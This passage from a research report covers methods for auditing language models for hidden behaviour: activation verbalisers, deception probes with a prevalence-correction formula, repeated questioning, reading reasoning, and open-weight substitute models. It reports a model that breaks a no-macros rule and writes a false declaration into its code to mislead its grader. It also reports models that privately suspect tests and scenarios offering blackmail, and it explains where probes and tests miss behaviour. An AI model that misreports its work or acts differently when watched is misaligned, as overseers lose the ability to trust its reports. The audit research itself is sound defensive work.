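The comparison calls for caution. An audit counted as successful if it showed that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases, and the researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which an agent limited to conversation has few ways to produce. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had the fictional study in its own weights and may have supplied some of the answer itself. When the researchers trained the verbaliser at a later layer, its explanations didn't mention reward models. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fictional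 study, searching alone worked well and the verbaliser added nothing. Access to training data can therefore replace access to activations in some audits.

The explanations are often wrong about details, and sometimes quote phrases that don't appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the text, and there is no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

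The tool also takes a lot of compute. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for a 27-billion-parameter model, and the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Building the tool requires a copy of the model, so an auditor who receives only exported activations couldn't build one, although a developer could run it for them.

### Estimating how common a behaviour is

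Suppose an auditor does get to use a probe, but it makes too many mistakes to settle individual cases. It may still show how common a behaviour is. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the correction. Let p be the true share of cases with the behaviour and q the share that the probe flags. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the probe catches, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it leaves alone, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged cases are the true ones it catches plus the innocent ones it wrongly flags:

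q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Solving for p gives

p = (q − false positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a probe with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of conversations, the true share is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. In 1,000 conversations, about 59 would be true cases. The probe would flag 53 of them and wrongly flag 47 of the other 941, and the auditor would still not know which of the 100 flags were correct.

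The formula is valid only if both error rates hold for the conversations under study. If the auditor measured them on different data, the estimate can be badly wrong. The table shows what the true share would be if the probe still flagged 10% of conversations but its real error rates differed from the measured ones.

| Real sensitivity | Real false positive rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5.9% |
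| 90% | 3% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 5% | 9.1% |

An auditor who kept using the old rates would report 5.9% in every row. A rise of five points in the false positive rate is enough to make a behaviour that never occurs look fairly common, and probes have shown larger rises on new data. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, such as a negative share when the probe flags a smaller proportion of cases than the assumed false positive rate. That reveals the problem, but an answer between 0% and 100% doesn't show that the rates are right.

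Weak probes also need much more data. If two probes flag the same share of cases, the random error in each estimate is proportional to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 1,000 conversations, the probe in the example gives an estimate of 5.9%, with a margin of about 2 points either way. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.67, like the average for unfamiliar lies, that denominator would be at most about 0.24 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. At that threshold, the probe would also wrongly flag about 38% of innocent conversations, which adds more random error. The weaker probe would need roughly 30 times as many conversations for similar precision.

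The remedy is to label a random sample of conversations from the new setting, both flagged and unflagged, and measure the rates again. This is feasible for cyberattack requests but not yet for strategic deception, so the correction can't give a trustworthy figure for deception.

### Asking the model and repeating the question

The easiest substitute for a probe is a direct question. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model whether it had been truthful, the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" were typically as informative as a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn when it answered. They also object that the answer depends on the model's honesty, which is usually what is in doubt. Both objections are fair, but the probability of a denial is separate evidence from the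 denial itself, so an auditor should ask for the probability where the developer offers it.

When the developer doesn't share a model's output probabilities, researchers can estimate them by repeating the same question. If the model says "Yes" in 70 of 100 fresh conversations, its probability of saying "Yes" is about 70%, give or take 9 points.

Repeated choices are an especially good substitute for preference probes, because the probes get their labels from choices. An outsider can find out what a closed model tends to choose without its activations, by giving it the same pairs of tasks that Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma, in both orders and with a neutral option, and fitting utilities to the results. But the outsider can't steer the model to test what influences its choices, and has to run new comparisons for every new task.

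Repeating test questions can't reveal behaviour that those questions never trigger. If one test question in 1,000 would trigger it, Srivastava calculates that an auditor needs 2,996 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger depends on a secret key, no practical number of questions will reveal it. In Srivastava's analysis, probes avoid this limit, but part of their advantage comes from the assumption that the auditor with a probe also gets samples from real use. Those samples would also greatly help an auditor who has only text.

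### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show what it is trying to do when its answers don't. In Cooney's experiment with hidden beliefs, a language model that read the reasoning did much better than the activation probes, but Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

But models leave things out of what they write. Anthropic ran its verbaliser on tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding. In 16% of transcripts, the explanations indicated that the model suspected a test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations. The researchers read explanations for 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test, so reading more tokens would have given a higher number. The figures therefore don't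 measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The ranking of these three settings is more informative, and it changed as expected when the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more realistic.

In one test, which gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning revealed more than the activations did. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Claude's writing than in the verbaliser's output. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage. An auditor with access to both the written reasoning and the activations should examine both.

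Sometimes the text already contains the important evidence. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The verbaliser's output suggested that the model meant to mislead the task's grader. This helps explain the behaviour, but anyone who read the code could have seen that the declaration was false.

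### Probing a similar open-weight model

An outsider can also run a closed model's transcripts through an open-weight model and probe that model's activations. *AgentDecept* did this with Gemini's transcripts, using GLM as the open-weight model. The probe may detect signs of deception that a keyword search would miss, but it can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

Alternatively, an auditor can study deception in an open-weight model and assume that the closed model works similarly. Goyal and colleagues found that the benefit of access varied widely among four open-weight models of broadly similar size, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption. It is safer to use open-weight models to find out which methods fail. A probe that can't distinguish lying from following an instruction on Llama shouldn't be trusted to do so on a closed model without further evidence.

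To find out whether a substitute model is good enough, researchers can compare a classifier trained on a model's own activations with one trained on the substitute's activations for the same inputs. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test whether a model has private information about whether its answers are correct. The test is most informative on questions where the models differ, because if both get the same questions right, a classifier trained on either will predict the success of both and any private information will be hidden. For a closed model, outsiders can train only the classifier that uses the substitute's activations, so only the developer can complete the comparison.
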